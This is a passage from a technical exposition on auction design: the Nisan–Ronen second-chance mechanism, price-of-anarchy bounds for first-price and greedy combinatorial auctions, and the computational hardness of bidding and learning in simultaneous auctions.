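The payments need one more correction. In the first row of the table, Gus gets item 1, which is worth 1.5 to him. Without him, the algorithm would have given Hana both items, worth 3 to her instead of 1. He therefore pays 2 and loses 0.5, although he was honest. To prevent this, Nisan and Ronen replace the algorithm with a version that also tries setting each bidder's valuation to zero, one bidder at a time, and keeps the best allocation it finds. Here, ignoring Gus gives Hana both items, and Gus pays nothing. Honest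 bidders then never end up with a negative utility, at the cost of $n$ extra runs each time the seller uses the algorithm. (In an auction this small, the extra runs would also have found Hana's improvement without her appeal.)

### Feasibly dominant actions

Appeals do not make honesty a dominant strategy. A bidder's best response would have to lead to the best allocation in the algorithm's range, and finding it is, at least intuitively, as hard as the problem that the seller could not solve. Nisan and Ronen therefore ask only whether a bidder knows of a better strategy than honesty.

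An action $a_i$ in this mechanism consists of a declaration and an appeal. A revision function $b_i$ describes what the bidder knows. Given the others' actions $a_{-i}$, it returns the action that the bidder would switch to on learning them, or nothing if the bidder would not switch. An action $a_i$ is feasibly dominant if

$$u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge u_i\big(b_i(a_{-i}), a_{-i}\big)$$

for every $a_{-i}$ at which $b_i$ returns an action. In other words, the bidder cannot think of any situation in which they know a better action. An action is feasibly truthful if it is feasibly dominant and declares the bidder's real valuation.

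Nisan and Ronen illustrate feasible dominance with a chess match between computer programs submitted by Alice and Bob. Alice cannot compute the best possible program. Her program is feasibly dominant if she knows of no program Bob might submit that would make her wish she had entered a different one.

The strength of the concept depends on how much the bidder knows. If the revision function always returns a best response, "feasibly dominant" means the same as "dominant". If it never returns anything, every action is feasibly dominant, even a wildly false declaration. The definition therefore implies only that an uninformed bidder knows of no reason to lie, not that the bidder will be honest. Nisan and Ronen add a reason to prefer honesty. A false declaration can lead the algorithm to a worse allocation, and it also makes the seller compare the resulting allocations using the wrong values.

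The designer can publish advice and say exactly which strategies follow it, but a revision function exists only in the bidder's mind. The designer therefore can't check whether a particular bidder has a feasibly truthful action, and has to make an assumption about what bidders know.

### Bidders who have studied only the algorithm

The main theorem assumes that a bidder has studied the seller's algorithm but not the appeals that others might submit. Formally, the revision function returns an action only when all the other bidders' appeals are empty. Suppose the algorithm, the revision function and any appeal it recommends each take at most time $T$. If the seller's time limit is a large enough multiple of $T$, the bidder has a feasibly truthful action.

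The proof constructs it. The bidder declares $v_i$ and submits an appeal that works as follows:

1. It reads the others' declarations $w_{-i}$ and uses the revision function to find the action that the bidder would have switched to. This action consists of a declaration $w_i$, possibly false, and an appeal $\tau$.
2. It forms the list $w = (w_i, w_{-i})$ and computes $\tau(w)$, the list that the recommended appeal would have returned.
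3. It runs the algorithm on both lists and compares the results by their welfare, using the bidder's real valuation and the others' declared ones.
4. It returns whichever list gave the better result.

(In the published proof, the appeal returns the better allocation itself. Since appeals return declarations, it has to return the list that leads to that allocation.)

If the bidder had switched in any situation covered by the revision function, the seller would have chosen between $k(w)$ and $k(\tau(w))$, judging them by a declaration that may be false. With the honest action, the seller compares the better of these two allocations with $k(v_i, w_{-i})$, judging them by the bidder's real valuation. The chosen allocation therefore has at least as much welfare by the measure that determines the bidder's utility. The term $h_i$ is the same in both cases because the others' actions have not changed,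 so the bidder would have gained nothing by switching.

The appeal runs the revision function once, the recommended appeal once and the algorithm twice, so it takes a little more than $4T$ time. In Hana's program, a simple case, the revision function recommends {3, 0, 0} when Gus declares less than 2, and the appeal tests that recommendation before using it.

### Rivals' appeals, time limits and equilibrium

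The theorem does not cover a bidder who knows something about the others' appeals. Suppose Gus's appeal contains an excellent search routine but uses it only when some bidder declares no value for single items. Hana might want to declare {3, 0, 0} to trigger the routine. Her own appeal cannot trigger it, because Gus's appeal takes her declaration as input, not the list that her appeal returns. If the routine finds a good enough allocation, Hana gains by lying.

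Nisan and Ronen think this is unlikely because there are vast numbers of possible appeals with no apparent structure. That seems right for a one-off auction among strangers. But if a few firms meet every month and buy their appeals from the same software company, they might know a lot about each other's programs. Nisan and Ronen suggest letting bidders submit "meta-appeals", which would change the input to other bidders' appeals, but leave the idea to future work. They also extend the theorem to a bidder who has studied a limited number of possible rival appeals. If the number of these appeals and their running times are of order $n^d$, the bidder's own appeal takes time of order $n^{2d}$. With 10 bidders and $d = 2$, the time rises from about 100 units to about 10,000.

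The time limit is therefore a compromise. Without one, honesty would be a dominant strategy for a bidder whose appeal is a program that searches for the best possible input, but the program might run for centuries. If the limit is short, a bidder may know a useful lie but have no time to test it in an appeal, and so be tempted again to lie in the bid itself. The seller has to choose the limit without knowing how much each bidder knows. Nisan and Ronen suggest that bidders could buy extra time, or earn it by giving examples in which their appeal improves the result. They expect short limits to be enough in practice but offer no evidence.

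They also looked for a natural limit on the bidders' computing power that would make honesty an equilibrium, but did not find one, and they call this "an intriguing open problem". *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) sets out a framework that might help. In one of its examples, a player has to say whether a large number is prime. In standard game theory, the only equilibrium is to give the right answer, however many digits the number has. The framework instead lets a player's utility depend on how complex their computation is, and it can account for the effort of searching for a better strategy than the one a designer recommends. An honest declaration with a simple appeal might then be an equilibrium if the effort of finding a profitable lie outweighed the gain from it. Applying this to an auction would require an estimate of that effort, which falls as computers and algorithms improve.

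### Evidence from related designs

Nisan and Ronen stress that nobody had tested the second-chance mechanism, and that experiments should check whether bidders are honest. As indirect evidence, they mention experiments from 1989 in which auctions that let bidders improve a provisional allocation over several rounds were relatively successful. They think their argument may partly explain this success, but those auctions had different and more complicated rules.

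In *Boost+*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the Ethereum blockchain. Every 12 seconds, the network adds a block of transactions, and specialized firms called builders compete to assemble the most profitable one. Traders called searchers submit bundles of transactions with bids for including them. Under the proposal, builders submit their algorithms to a secure system, which runs them all on the same transactions and keeps the block with the highest total payment. Nisan and Ronen had considered letting bidders submit whole allocation algorithms but thought that writing one might demand too much of them. In Boost+, the builders, who already write such algorithms, do this work instead of the bidders. The system runs each algorithm in isolation, so that no builder can see another's program or leak the searchers' bids.

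The system also runs a baseline algorithm, which finds the exact optimum within a set of blocks that does not depend on the bids. Because this set is a restricted range, VCG payments based on it are truthful. The baseline is fast because most transactions conflict with few others, so it can often try every combination within a group of conflicting ones. If a builder's algorithm finds a better block, the builder receives the amount by which that block beats the second-best.

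Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy for builders. It is also dominant for searchers whose transactions do not conflict with anyone else's, and for all searchers when the baseline beats every submitted algorithm. Zhang and colleagues compared the baseline with a set of existing algorithms on historical transactions, and it produced the most valuable block in 53.2% of cases. If builders submitted those same algorithms, searchers with conflicting transactions would have no guarantee in the other 46.8% that honesty is their best strategy. The test used past bids, so it does not show whether searchers would bid honestly in either case.

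## Pay-your-bid auctions with nearly optimal bidding

Unlike the second-chance mechanism, a pay-your-bid auction is not designed to encourage honest bidding. Each winner pays their own bid, so bidding one's full value brings no profit even if the bid wins, and bidders bid less than their values. The simplest case is the first-price auction for a single item. Google's Ad Manager moved to this format in 2019 for transparency, according to *Robust Analysis of First-Price Auctions with Large Supply* (Hartline, Shah and von Allmen, 2026).

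Welfare falls when a bidder with a high value shades their bid more than a lower-value rival does and loses. The price of anarchy measures the worst such loss as the lowest ratio of equilibrium welfare to the highest possible welfare, over all valuations and all equilibria. (Many computer scientists use the inverse.) *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) shows that looking for the equilibria themselves is futile, because they become very complicated once bidders' values come from different distributions. Most bounds instead come from a proof method called smoothness. The method is to pick a simple alternative bid for each bidder, note that an equilibrium bid must give the bidder at least as much utility, and add up these comparisons to get a lower bound on utility plus revenue, which together make up welfare.

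### Individual and competitive efficiency

In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Hartline (2026) splits a smoothness proof into two parts. Both use a bidder's critical bid $\hat b_i$, the lowest bid that would win given the others' bids.

Individual efficiency describes how well bidders solve their bidding problem. An outcome has individual efficiency $\eta$ if every bidder satisfies

$$u_i + \hat b_i \ge \eta\, v_i.$$

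A bidder may have a low utility, but only if strong competition explains it.

Competitive efficiency measures how fully an auction turns competition into revenue, and it depends only on the auction's rules. Let $\text{OPT}(\hat b)$ be the highest possible welfare if each bidder's value equalled their critical bid. An auction has competitive efficiency $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1, if its revenue is at least $\mu\,\text{OPT}(\hat b)$ for every list of bids.

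Suppose Ivo, Jana and Kai value an item at 10, 20 and 30, and each bids half their value in a first-price auction.

| Bidder | Value | Bid | Critical bid | Utility | Utility plus critical bid, as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 150% |
| Jana | 20 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 75% |
| Kai | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 83% |

Jana has the lowest share, so the individual efficiency is 0.75. She could do better by bidding 16, which would win her the item and give her a utility of 4. Revenue is 15, the same as the highest critical bid. In a first-price auction, competitive efficiency is always 1, because only one bidder can win and no critical bid exceeds the highest bid, which the seller collects.

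If the three bid 10, 20 and 20 and Kai wins the tie, nobody can gain by changing their bid. Every critical bid is now 20. Kai's utility of 10 plus the critical bid equals Kai's value of 30. Jana's utility of 0 plus the critical bid equals her value of 20, and Ivo's sum exceeds his value, so the individual efficiency is 1.

### Why the two measures multiply

Welfare is at least $\mu\eta$ times the optimum if no bidder has negative utility. To prove this, let $x_i^*$ be 1 if bidder $i$ wins in the optimal allocation and 0 otherwise.

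1. Multiply the critical bid and the value in the first inequality by $x_i^*$. For bidders who should win, nothing changes. For the others, the inequality now says only that $u_i \ge 0$. Adding up all the bidders gives
$$\sum_i u_i + \sum_i \hat b_i x_i^* \ge \eta\,\text{OPT}(v).$$
2. The second sum is the value of one possible allocation at the critical bids, so it is at most $\text{OPT}(\hat b)$, and therefore at most the revenue divided by $\mu$.
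3. Because $\mu \le 1$, dividing the utilities by $\mu$ as well can only increase the left side. Utilities and revenue add up to welfare, so welfare divided by $\mu$ is at least $\eta\,\text{OPT}(v)$.

This covers bidders who know their critical bids but may get only a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the utility of a best response. A winner's best response would give utility $v_i - \hat b_i$, so the winner gets at least $(1-\varepsilon)(v_i - \hat b_i)$, and adding $\hat b_i$ gives at least $(1-\varepsilon)v_i$. A loser gets zero utility, which is a large enough share only if a best response would also give zero, so $\hat b_i \ge v_i$. A first-price auction therefore achieves at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimum in such a near-equilibrium.

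For a single item, even this is too pessimistic. Every loser's value is at most the winning bid, which is at most the winner's value, so the item always goes to a bidder with the highest value. If Kai bids 21 when 20 would have won, Kai loses a tenth of the possible utility, but the extra 1 goes to the seller and welfare stays at 30.

### Bidding without knowing the competition

Bidders rarely know their critical bids in advance. Kai has to choose one bid against a range of possible rival bids. From now on, $u_i$ and $\hat B_i$ stand for the average utility and the average critical bid. The product rule still holds on average, because an auction's competitive efficiency applies to every possible list of bids.

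A best response has an individual efficiency of at least 1/2. Suppose Kai has a value of 30 for winning and bids 15. If the critical bid is below 15, Kai wins and has a utility of 15. Otherwise, the critical bid is at least 15. Kai's utility and the critical bid therefore always add up to at least 15, half of Kai's value. A best response gives Kai at least as much expected utility as bidding 15, so the sum is still at least 15 on average.

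Syrgkanis and Tardos improved this to $1-1/e$, about 63%, by comparing the best response with a random bid. The bidder draws $b$ from the range between 0 and $(1-1/e)v$ with density $1/(v-b)$. For Kai, the range ends at about 19. Against a critical bid $\hat b$ in this range, only draws above $\hat b$ win. A winning draw earns $v-b$, which cancels the density, so the average utility is simply the length of the range above $\hat b$:

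$$\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v - \hat b.$$

If the critical bid is above the range, the bidder's utility is 0 and this expression is negative, so the utility from the random bid is still at least as large as the expression. Averaging over critical bids gives $u + \hat B \ge (1-1/e)v$. Every equilibrium of a first-price auction therefore achieves at least 63% of the optimum.

*Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria* (Hartline, Hoy and Taggart, 2023) repeats an example in which welfare falls exactly this low. One bidder values the item at 100. Two rivals share a random value, which is at most $x$ with probability $1/(e(1-x/100))$ for $x$ from 0 to about 63, and both bid that value. Every bid in that range gives the first bidder the same average utility, 36.8, so bidding 0 is a best response. If the first bidder bids 0 and wins ties, that bidder wins only when the rivals' value is also 0, which happens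 36.8% of the time, and average welfare is 63.2 instead of 100.

The example requires rivals' values to be correlated. Jin and Lu proved in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (2022) that if all values are independent, the price of anarchy is $1-1/e^2$, about 86%. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. Its bound rises from 63% to 82% when competition is close enough that the second-highest value is always at least half the average highest value. Both results assume exact best responses.

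### What nearly optimal bidding costs

Now suppose that a bidder faces uncertainty and also gets only a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the best-response utility $u^*$. Since a best response satisfies $u^* \ge (1-1/e)v - \hat B$,

$$\begin{aligned}
u \ge (1-\varepsilon)u^* &\ge (1-\varepsilon)\big((1-\tfrac1e)v - \hat B\big)\\
&\ge (1-\varepsilon)(1-\tfrac1e)v - \hat B.
\end{aligned}$$

The individual efficiency is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-1/e)$. For example, if every bidder gets at least 90% of the utility of a best response, a first-price auction achieves at least about 57% of the optimum.

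The guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the error, whereas in the posted-price example Ana's small mistake destroyed almost all the welfare. In a first-price auction, she would have had to outbid Ben for the south licence, which would have been a very expensive mistake if he was bidding sensibly. High competitive efficiency means that taking an item from someone else costs roughly what they would have bid. Some auctions for several items lack this property.

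### An exact allocation rule that can lose 99%

The simplest bidders in the ascending auction each want one particular bundle, and the seller knows which. In the natural extension of the first-price auction to these bidders, the seller picks the compatible bids with the highest total and charges each winner their bid.

Suppose there are 100 items. Each of 100 small bidders wants a different item and values it at 1. Two large bidders each want all 100 items and value the whole lot at 1. The large bidders both bid 1 and the small ones bid 0. One large bidder wins, and welfare is 1 instead of 100.

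No bidder can gain by changing only their own bid. A large bidder who bids less loses to the other one, and a small bidder would have to bid 1 to beat the bid for the lot. The individual efficiency is 1, so neither uncertainty nor poor bidding causes the inefficiency. But the small bidders' critical bids add up to 100, while revenue is 1, so the competitive efficiency is only 1/100, or $1/m$ with $m$ items. The two large bidders push the price up to what the lot is worth to them, but that price does not reflect the loss to the 100 small bidders.

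The small bidders could win together by bidding just over 0.01 each. If they win ties, bids of exactly 0.01 are an equilibrium with the full welfare of 100. But the price of anarchy is based on the worst equilibrium, and under the exact rule the small bidders have to find the good one themselves.

### Greedy allocation by bid and bundle size

*Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, by Lehmann and colleagues, proposes a greedy rule that divides each bid by the square root of the number of items in its bundle. The seller goes through the bids from the highest quotient to the lowest and accepts each one that shares no items with a bid already accepted.

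The square root is a compromise. If the seller ranked by the bid alone, a bid of 1.01 for all 100 items would block 100 bids of 1, each for a different item. If the seller ranked by the bid per item, a bid of 1.01 for one item would block a bid of 100 for the whole lot. Either way, the seller could end up with about 1% of the best total. With the square root, the seller gets the higher total in both cases.

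This rule always achieves at least $1/\sqrt m$ of the highest possible total of bids. An accepted bid $a$ for $w$ items blocks at most $w$ bids in the best selection, because each blocked bid needs a different one of those $w$ items. A blocked bid for $w_i$ items is at most $(a/\sqrt w)\sqrt{w_i}$, since it ranked no higher. The blocked bids share no items, so their sizes $w_i$ add up to at most $m$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square roots of these sizes add up to at most $\sqrt{wm}$. The blocked bids therefore total at most $a\sqrt m$. Summing over all accepted bids gives the bound.

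In the example with 100 items, the large bidders' bids of 1 now rank at 0.1. A small bidder who bids 0.11 ranks higher, wins and has a utility of 0.89, so the bad equilibrium disappears without any coordination. Her win also blocks both large bidders, which lets all the other small bidders win.

#### Why the losers' bids matter

The exact and greedy rules give different results when several losers raise their bids at once. Under the exact rule, 100 losers can win together even if each bids far below its critical bid of 1, so their critical bids greatly overstate how much it would take to displace the winner.

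Under the greedy rule, a bidder loses only when a higher-ranked winner already holds one of the items the bidder wants. Even if all the losers raise their bids together, the winners and losers stay the same as long as each loser bids below its critical bid. Hartline calls such a rule coalitionally non-bossy.

The property makes the competitive efficiency at least as high as the algorithm's own guarantee. If every loser's bid is raised to their critical bid, with ties still going to the winners, the winners and the revenue do not change. At these bids, the algorithm collects at least $1/\sqrt m$ of the highest possible total. That total is at least $\text{OPT}(\hat b)$, because the winners' bids are also at least as high as their critical bids. The competitive efficiency is therefore at least $1/\sqrt m$.

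Multiplying by the individual efficiency gives the following guaranteed shares of the optimum, with 100 items in the two combinatorial auctions.

| Auction | Competitive efficiency | Best responses, rival bids known | Best responses under uncertainty | 90% of best-response utility under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, one item | 100% | 100% | 63% | 57% |
| Exact rule, 100 items | 1% | 1% | 0.63% | 0.57% |
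| Greedy rule, 100 items | 10% | 10% | 6.3% | 5.7% |

For greedy auctions in exact equilibrium, the factor of 63% is mostly an artefact of the proof. Borodin and Lucier, who began this line of work in *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions* (2009), have a sharper bound. *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (2014), which introduced an early form of the two-part analysis, reports it. If the algorithm guarantees $1/c$ of the highest total, the auction achieves at least $1/(c + O(c^2/e^c))$ of the optimum. The extra term quickly becomes negligible as $c$ grows, so with many items the guarantee is close to the full $1/\sqrt m$.

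#### The limit for pay-your-bid rules

No pay-your-bid rule for these bidders can have a competitive efficiency of more than order $1/\sqrt m$. Dütting and Kesselheim (2015), in *Algorithms against anarchy*, show that greedy rules are optimal here, even among rules that cannot be run in polynomial time. Their result concerns the guarantees that smoothness can prove, but low competitive efficiency usually means that a bad equilibrium exists too. Hartline and colleagues (2023) construct one from the bids that show the low efficiency by giving each winner a twin who wants the same bundle. The winner and the twin both value the bundle at the winning bid and bid that amount, so neither can safely bid less. The losers who should have won value their bundles at exactly their critical bids, so they cannot win at a profit. Welfare then equals revenue, while the optimal welfare is at least the total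 of these losers' critical bids.

For the greedy rule, this gives an example in which 100 small bidders each value their item at 0.1 but bid 0, while two other bidders each bid 1 for all the items. The resulting welfare is 1, although 10 was possible.

Even with honest bids, achieving a guarantee much better than $1/\sqrt m$ is NP-hard, so computation and incentives impose nearly the same limit for different reasons. A seller who could solve every allocation problem exactly would gain nothing in the worst equilibrium, and switching to the exact rule would lower the guarantee from 10% to 1%.

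A pay-your-bid auction is not necessary when each bidder wants only one bundle, because Lehmann and colleagues also give payments that make their greedy auction truthful. The argument for charging winners their own bids is that the payment is simple and easy to check. As Trivedi and colleagues point out, the winner does not have to trust the platform to report a rival's bid correctly.

### Small errors that count as large ones

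Measuring errors as a share of utility produces odd results when there is little utility to gain. Suppose Kai's value is only 20.50 and Jana's is still 20. Kai bids 19.50 and Jana bids 20, so Jana wins. Kai could have made a profit of almost 0.50 but made none, which is 0% of the utility of a best response, so the guarantee falls to zero. Yet welfare is 20 out of 20.50, or 98% of the optimum.

The 2026 paper on large supply by Hartline and colleagues measures errors in money instead. If $k$ identical units are for sale, each bidder wants one, nobody bids above their value, and nobody falls short of a best response by more than $\varepsilon$ on average, then

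$$\frac{\text{welfare}}{\text{optimum}} \ge \eta - \varepsilon\cdot\frac{k}{\text{optimum}}.$$

Jana and Kai both miss up to 0.50. With known bids, $\eta$ is 1, and the bound is $1 - 0.50/20.50$, exactly the 98% they achieve. If 1,000 units are worth an average of 20 each in the best allocation, errors of up to 1 per bidder lower the guarantee by five percentage points.

If bidders' values are independent and spread over a common range without gaps, the highest losing and lowest winning bids become predictable as the number of units $k$ grows, and exact equilibria approach the full optimum. With errors of $\varepsilon$, the loss in the limit is at most of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. According to the paper, Jeroen Swinkels pointed out that his earlier method reduces this to order $\varepsilon$. The 63% bound is therefore far too pessimistic for a large sale of identical goods,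 even if people bid somewhat carelessly.

Neither measure helps much with large overbids. If Ivo types 100 instead of 10, he wins, and welfare falls to a third of the optimum. His utility is −90, so the first step of the product proof fails.

### When even a near-best bid is hard to find

A bidder who wants one item or one bundle only has to choose a number, and the proofs require less of that number than "nearly a best response" suggests. For an individual efficiency of 1/2, bidders only have to do as well as they would by bidding half their value. A bidder who always bids half meets this condition without computing anything or forming any belief about rivals. The same holds in the greedy auction, where this behaviour still guarantees $1/(2\sqrt m)$ of the optimum.

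The assumption that bidders bid nearly optimally is much stronger when they can combine items in many ways. Suppose a seller runs a separate first-price auction for each of $m$ items, and a bidder with a submodular valuation knows all the rival bids. Those bids act as posted prices, because the bidder can win any item by bidding slightly more. Finding a best response then means answering a demand query, and it is NP-hard to guarantee even a tiny fraction of the highest utility. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, a theorem about nearly optimal bidders may therefore describe bidders that no fast algorithm could imitate on every input. Sellers of many items need a condition that bidders can meet with less computation, such as having little regret on average after many rounds.

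## Simultaneous second-price auctions with bidders who learn

Sellers often auction many items at once without taking bids on bundles. On eBay, for example, a buyer who wants a combination of items has to bid on each item separately. In a simultaneous second-price auction, each bidder submits one bid for each of $m$ items, and the seller runs a separate second-price auction for each item. Running these auctions takes the seller almost no computation.

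Bidding is also easy for bidders with additive valuations, because they can treat each auction separately and bid their value for the item. Other bidders have no obvious bid. Suppose Lena needs one camera and values either of two models at 10. If she bids 10 on both and her rivals bid 8 on each, she pays 16 for something worth 10. If she bids on only one, she may lose it while the other sells for 1. Bidding 5 on each is safe, but she gets nothing whenever her rivals bid 6 on each.

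Complements make this worse, because a buyer who values only the complete set may win part of it and pay for items that are useless alone. Equilibrium welfare can then fall to order $1/\sqrt m$ of the optimum, so the positive results below cover only subadditive valuations or narrower classes.

### Welfare in equilibrium

In *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012) consider subadditive bidders whose valuations are drawn independently from known distributions. They prove that every equilibrium achieves, on average, at least a quarter of the optimal welfare in simultaneous second-price auctions and at least half in simultaneous first-price auctions.

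The second-price result needs a limit on bids, even with a single item. Suppose one bidder values the item at 0 and bids 101, while another values it at 100 and bids 0. The first wins for free, and the second would have to pay 101 to win. Neither can gain by changing their bid, yet welfare is 0. Feldman and colleagues exclude such cases with either of two no-overbidding conditions. The strong condition requires that a bidder's bids on any set of items add up to no more than the set is worth to them. The weak condition requires this only on average, and only for the items the bidder wins. Under the strong condition, Lena may bid 5 on each camera but not 10 on each. Under the weak condition, she may bid 10 on each if others always outbid her on exactly one.

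The proof gives each bidder an alternative bid and uses the fact that an equilibrium bid does at least as well.

1. Let $S$ be the bundle that a bidder would get in the best allocation. The highest rival bids on its items follow some probability distribution. The bidder draws a separate list of bids from the same distribution.
2. The items on which the bidder's list is higher and those on which the rivals' list is higher together make up $S$. By subadditivity, the values of these two parts add up to at least $v(S)$. The two lists are interchangeable, so the bidder's part is worth at least $v(S)/2$ on average. The bidder pays at most the total of their own list, which on average equals the total of the rivals' bids on $S$.
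3. Adding up all the bidders, total utility is at least half the optimum minus the total of the winning bids.
4. In a first-price auction, the winning bids are the revenue, so utility and revenue together give a welfare of at least half the optimum. In a second-price auction, no-overbidding implies that the winning bids total at most the welfare. Total utility is also at most the welfare, so twice the welfare is at least half the optimum.

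(Because valuations are private, the bidder actually imagines valuations for the rivals and aims for the best bundle given those. In the second-price case, the proof also trims the drawn bids to avoid overbidding.)

The guarantee of a quarter of the optimum may be pessimistic, since the paper's bad example still reaches 48.5%. The assumption that valuations are independent matters more, because if they are correlated, the guarantee can shrink to order $1/n^{1/6}$ with $n$ bidders.

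In a first-price auction for one item, bidders could secure a welfare guarantee by always bidding half their value. The alternative bid in this proof is much harder to make, because a bidder would have to know the distribution of rival bids and solve the allocation problem to find $S$. The proof only requires that such a bid exists, because the equilibrium assumption implies that no bidder would gain in expectation by switching to it.

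### Best responses to uncertain rivals

*Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity* (Cai and Papadimitriou, 2014) proved that bidders may be unable to compute such an equilibrium, or even a best response to rivals whose strategies they know. The proof turns an arbitrary logical formula into an auction with one item for each variable and one extra item. For each variable's item, a coin toss decides whether a rival values it at 1 or at 3. Another rival, whose value is known, wants the extra item. These rivals are additive, so they bid their values.

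The last bidder, Milo, has a submodular valuation in which each item adds about 2, so he should bid 2 on each variable's item. He then wins the item only when it costs 1. The items he wins describe a random assignment in which a variable is true exactly when he wins its item. If this assignment satisfies the formula, the extra item is worth slightly less to him.

Milo must decide whether to buy the extra item before he knows which other items he will win. Cai and Papadimitriou set the price of the extra item so that buying it is better exactly when the share $p$ of assignments that satisfy the formula is below one half. For example, three of the four assignments satisfy "$x$ or $y$", so with that formula Milo should leave the extra item. For arbitrary formulas, deciding whether $p$ is below one half is complete for the class PP, which contains NP and probably much harder problems. Verifying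 a best response is also PP-hard, so Milo cannot easily check a bid that someone else recommends.

Milo could, however, simulate a few thousand coin tosses and estimate $p$ to within a few percentage points. He would then choose the wrong plan only when the two were almost equally good. A second result, which allows for errors, is therefore more important. Finding an equilibrium in which every bidder gets a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the best-response utility is NP-hard for some constant $\varepsilon$. But the constant in the proof is somewhere between 0.00007% and 0.07%, so the result does not cover bidders who would accept a loss of 1%.

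Equilibria are also easier to find in practice when auctions are small. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) had neural networks play against copies of themselves and found approximate equilibria of sequential auctions that nobody had solved analytically. These games had only a few stages and simple bids.

Cai and Papadimitriou's results depend on bidders being uncertain about their rivals' valuations. If all valuations are known and submodular, a polynomial-time algorithm by Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira finds an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Computing an Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2014) shows that in some special cases, finding an equilibrium with high welfare is no harder than the allocation problem. But somebody has to collect all the valuations to run these algorithms,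 and an organizer who could do that could allocate the items directly.

### Regret over many rounds

Bidders who meet repeatedly, such as advertisers on a search engine, can learn from past prices without forming beliefs about one another. Let $\theta^t$ be the list of the highest rival bids in round $t$, and $u(b,\theta^t)$ the utility that the bids $b$ would earn against them. After $T$ rounds with bids $b^1,\dots,b^T$, the bidder's regret is

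$$\max_b \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u(b,\theta^t) \;-\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u(b^t,\theta^t).$$

A bidder's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more it would have earned per round by making the best fixed list of bids every time. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret tends to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the rivals do. If all bidders use such algorithms and do not overbid, average welfare is at least a constant fraction of the optimum, even with subadditive valuations.

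Standard no-regret algorithms keep a score for every possible action. With 50 items and only two possible bids on each, that means about $10^{15}$ scores. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015) prove in *Learning in Auctions* that no method can avoid this problem in general.

Suppose getting one or more items is worth a total of 10 to Nora. Each item costs 1 on its cheap days, and on other days its price is too high for her to win it. Item A is cheap on days 1 and 2, B on days 3 and 4, and C on days 2 and 3. Nora can bid 2 on any items she chooses, with the following results.

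| Items Nora bids on | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A and C | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 6.5 |
| A, B and C | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |

With A and C, she wins both items on day 2, when she needs only one, and neither on day 4. She wants to win something every day while bidding on as few items as possible. This is the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest collection of sets that together contain every element. Here the elements are days, and each item is the set of days on which it is cheap. If each item is cheap on $r$ of $k$ days, a selection of $s$ items that covers every day earns an average of

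$$v - \frac{r s}{k},$$

or $10 - s/2$ in Nora's case. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis set the value at $2km$, so that leaving a day uncovered never pays. Computing the highest average utility to within $1/(2k)$ would then give the size of the smallest cover to within a factor of 3, which is NP-hard.

Sampling would not help Nora the way it helps Milo, because she already has a complete list of days and prices. Her difficulty is searching through her possible bids.

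### Why a fast learner would solve set cover

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis use a learner's earnings to estimate the highest average utility, $u^*$, because the learner may change its bids every round and does not have to announce the best fixed bid.

1. Take a hard list of $k$ days, draw $T$ days from it at random, and run the learner on them.
2. The best fixed bid earns about $u^*$ per round on this sample. A learner with small regret must earn nearly as much.
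3. The learner cannot earn much more than $u^*$ either. It chooses its bids before each draw, and earlier draws contain no information about the next one. In every round its expected utility is therefore at most $u^*$, and over many rounds luck averages out.
4. The learner's average utility is thus close to $u^*$, and averaging several runs makes the estimate reliable enough to solve the NP-hard problem.

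If the learner ran in polynomial time and its regret shrank at a polynomial rate, this procedure would be a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. RP would then contain NP, which hardly anyone expects. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some polynomial-time randomized algorithm never wrongly answers yes and, when the correct answer is yes, gives it with probability at least one half. Repeating the algorithm twenty times cuts the chance of missing a yes to about one in a million.

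The result holds even for a bidder as simple as Nora who faces prices drawn from a fixed distribution, whether or not she is allowed to overbid. It does not rule out a method whose regret becomes small only after exponentially many rounds, or one that works well on the prices of a particular market. Nora herself has only eight selections to try.

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis also show that the difficulty comes more from optimization than from unpredictable prices. Suppose only $d$ different price lists can occur, utility lies between 0 and $H$, and an oracle computes the best bid against any past sequence of price lists. A learner can then keep its regret below $2H\sqrt{d/T}$, however many bids are possible.

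More recent work has found that equilibria of second-price auctions are hard to compute when advertisers have budgets. Some advertisers use pacing, which multiplies all their bids by a common factor to avoid overspending. Chen and Li proved that pacing equilibria are hard to approximate even to within a constant. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026), which cites this result, relates second-price auctions to FIXP, a class of problems about finding exact fixed points. These results are about equilibria, which learners with low regret need not reach.

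### No-envy learning

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis propose a weaker standard. A no-envy learner only has to do as well as a buyer who purchases one fixed bundle in every round. If $\bar\theta_j$ is the average price of item $j$, the learner's average utility must be at least

$$\max_S\Big(v(S) - \sum_{j\in S}\bar\theta_j\Big) - \varepsilon(T),$$

where $\varepsilon(T)$ tends to zero. The idea comes from Walrasian equilibrium, in which every buyer gets a favourite bundle at the market prices.

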